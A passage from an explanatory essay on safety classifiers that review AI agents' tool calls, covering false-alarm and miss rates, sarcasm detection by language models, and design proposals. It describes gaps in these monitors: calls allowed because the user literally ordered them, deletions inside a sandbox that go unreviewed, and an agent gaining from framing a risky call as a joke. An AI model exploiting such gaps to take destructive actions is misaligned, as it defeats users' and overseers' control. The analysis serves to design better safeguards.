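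A classifier that never missed anything would raise the share only to 9 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.4 percent would raise it to more than 17 percent. Anthropic uses a second pass to reduce false alarms. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary calls. Adding the second brought this down to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate on the 52 real actions from 6.6 to 17 percent.

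Adding another classifier that can also block calls may make things worse. Jing and colleagues tried this on 1,215 access requests. A second reviewer corrected the first one's only wrong approval, but it also rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed.

How much the 8 percent matters depends on who handles the alarms. If every alarm went to the designer, she would get 108 questions instead of 10,000, but so few would be justified that she might still stop reading them. Both companies instead send the refusal back to the agent, so a false alarm often means only that the agent has to try again. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

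### "Just delete everything, lol"

Suppose the office agent has produced ten bad versions of a presentation, and the user types "just delete everything, lol". The user may be joking out of frustration and want nothing deleted, or may want the ten versions deleted and have added "lol" to sound friendly. A classifier that recognised jokes could tell which the user meant, so it matters how well models recognise jokes.

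Researchers have mostly tested large language models on sarcasm. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes them as the best tools available for detecting it, though sensitive to the wording of the prompt and weaker on cultural nuance. *Sarc7* (2025), however, states that they generally perform poorly.

*MuVaC* (2026) reports how well models detect sarcasm in dialogue. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 found 83 percent of the sarcastic lines in one collection, but only 54 percent of the lines it flagged were sarcastic. In a second collection, it found 99 percent but was right about only half of those it flagged. A system built for the task found 89 percent of the sarcastic lines in the first collection and was right about 87 percent of those it flagged. The general models in this comparison were small and are now old, so the strongest current ones would probably do better.

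Models can also rely too much on surface cues. In examples from *Commander-GPT* (2025), one method took the mocking question "do you suffer from this related problem?:)" as sincere despite the smiley, while another tended to treat hashtags as marks of sarcasm. *Pun Unintended* (2025) found that most models associate puns with common phrasings, so they have trouble telling a real pun from a sentence that merely resembles one. "Lol" can cause the same mistakes, since people add it to both jokes and serious requests.

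The test results may not hold in an office. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) points out that many collections of sarcastic text come from social media, and that text lacks the voice and facial expressions that help people recognise sarcasm. The rarity of jokes is also a problem. If half the lines in the first collection were sarcastic, the purpose-built system wrongly flagged about 14 percent of the sincere ones. At that rate, if a user joked in one message out of 100, the system would catch 89 of the 100 jokes in 10,000 messages but also flag more than 1,300 serious messages, so only about 6 percent of its flags would be right.

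No published incident seems to match the presentation example, and current products' behaviour is hard to predict. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode with calls that a defence might need to block, and auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction was in the user's own message. This suggests that a joking order could pass because the user literally gave it. But Anthropic says auto mode would block an agent from deleting remote branches after a request to "clean up old branches", because the request is vague and the deletion is irreversible. "Everything" in the presentation example is also vague, so auto mode might block that action too.

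In Codex, the reviewer might never see the call that deletes the presentations. If they are in a folder that the agent can change freely, it can delete them without leaving the sandbox, so the call isn't reviewed. Some users also turn these protections off. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review in place. Sottiaux attributed the deletions to honest mistakes by the model, not to jokes.

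### Whether to ignore tone

Because these judgements are so unreliable, there is a good case for a classifier that ignores tone. If a deletion is permanent, the harness should hold it whether the user was laughing or furious. A rule based on effects also gives the agent nothing to gain by presenting a risky call as a joke, and it avoids Davidson's problem that any sign of seriousness can be part of the act. This works well for the presentations, because the harness can move all ten versions to the trash without having to interpret "lol".

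Classifiers have trouble with actions that look harmless. Suppose a colleague asks the user to cover a Saturday shift, and the user tells the agent, "Oh sure, tell him I'd *love* to give up my weekend." The agent emails the colleague, "I'd love to!" A check on effects lets the message through because it is polite, goes to one person and deletes nothing. A check on authorisation probably does too, because the user did say "tell him". The model's internal refusal signals probably wouldn't help either, because they respond to harm. By the evening the colleague may have booked a trip, and like Lucy with the farm, he would have had good reason to take the words seriously.

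The sarcasm is the only warning in that exchange, so a classifier that ignores tone cannot catch the mistake. A reasonable compromise is to let tone make a check stricter but never looser. The classifier could hold back an email if the tone suggested a joke, but it would not allow a deletion that the rules on effects had blocked just because the tone seemed serious.

This would still produce many false suspicions, about 15 for every real joke at the rates above. When the classifier suspects a joke, the agent should therefore delay sending the message rather than ask the user a question, since a colleague waiting to hear about Saturday would hardly notice a ten-minute delay.
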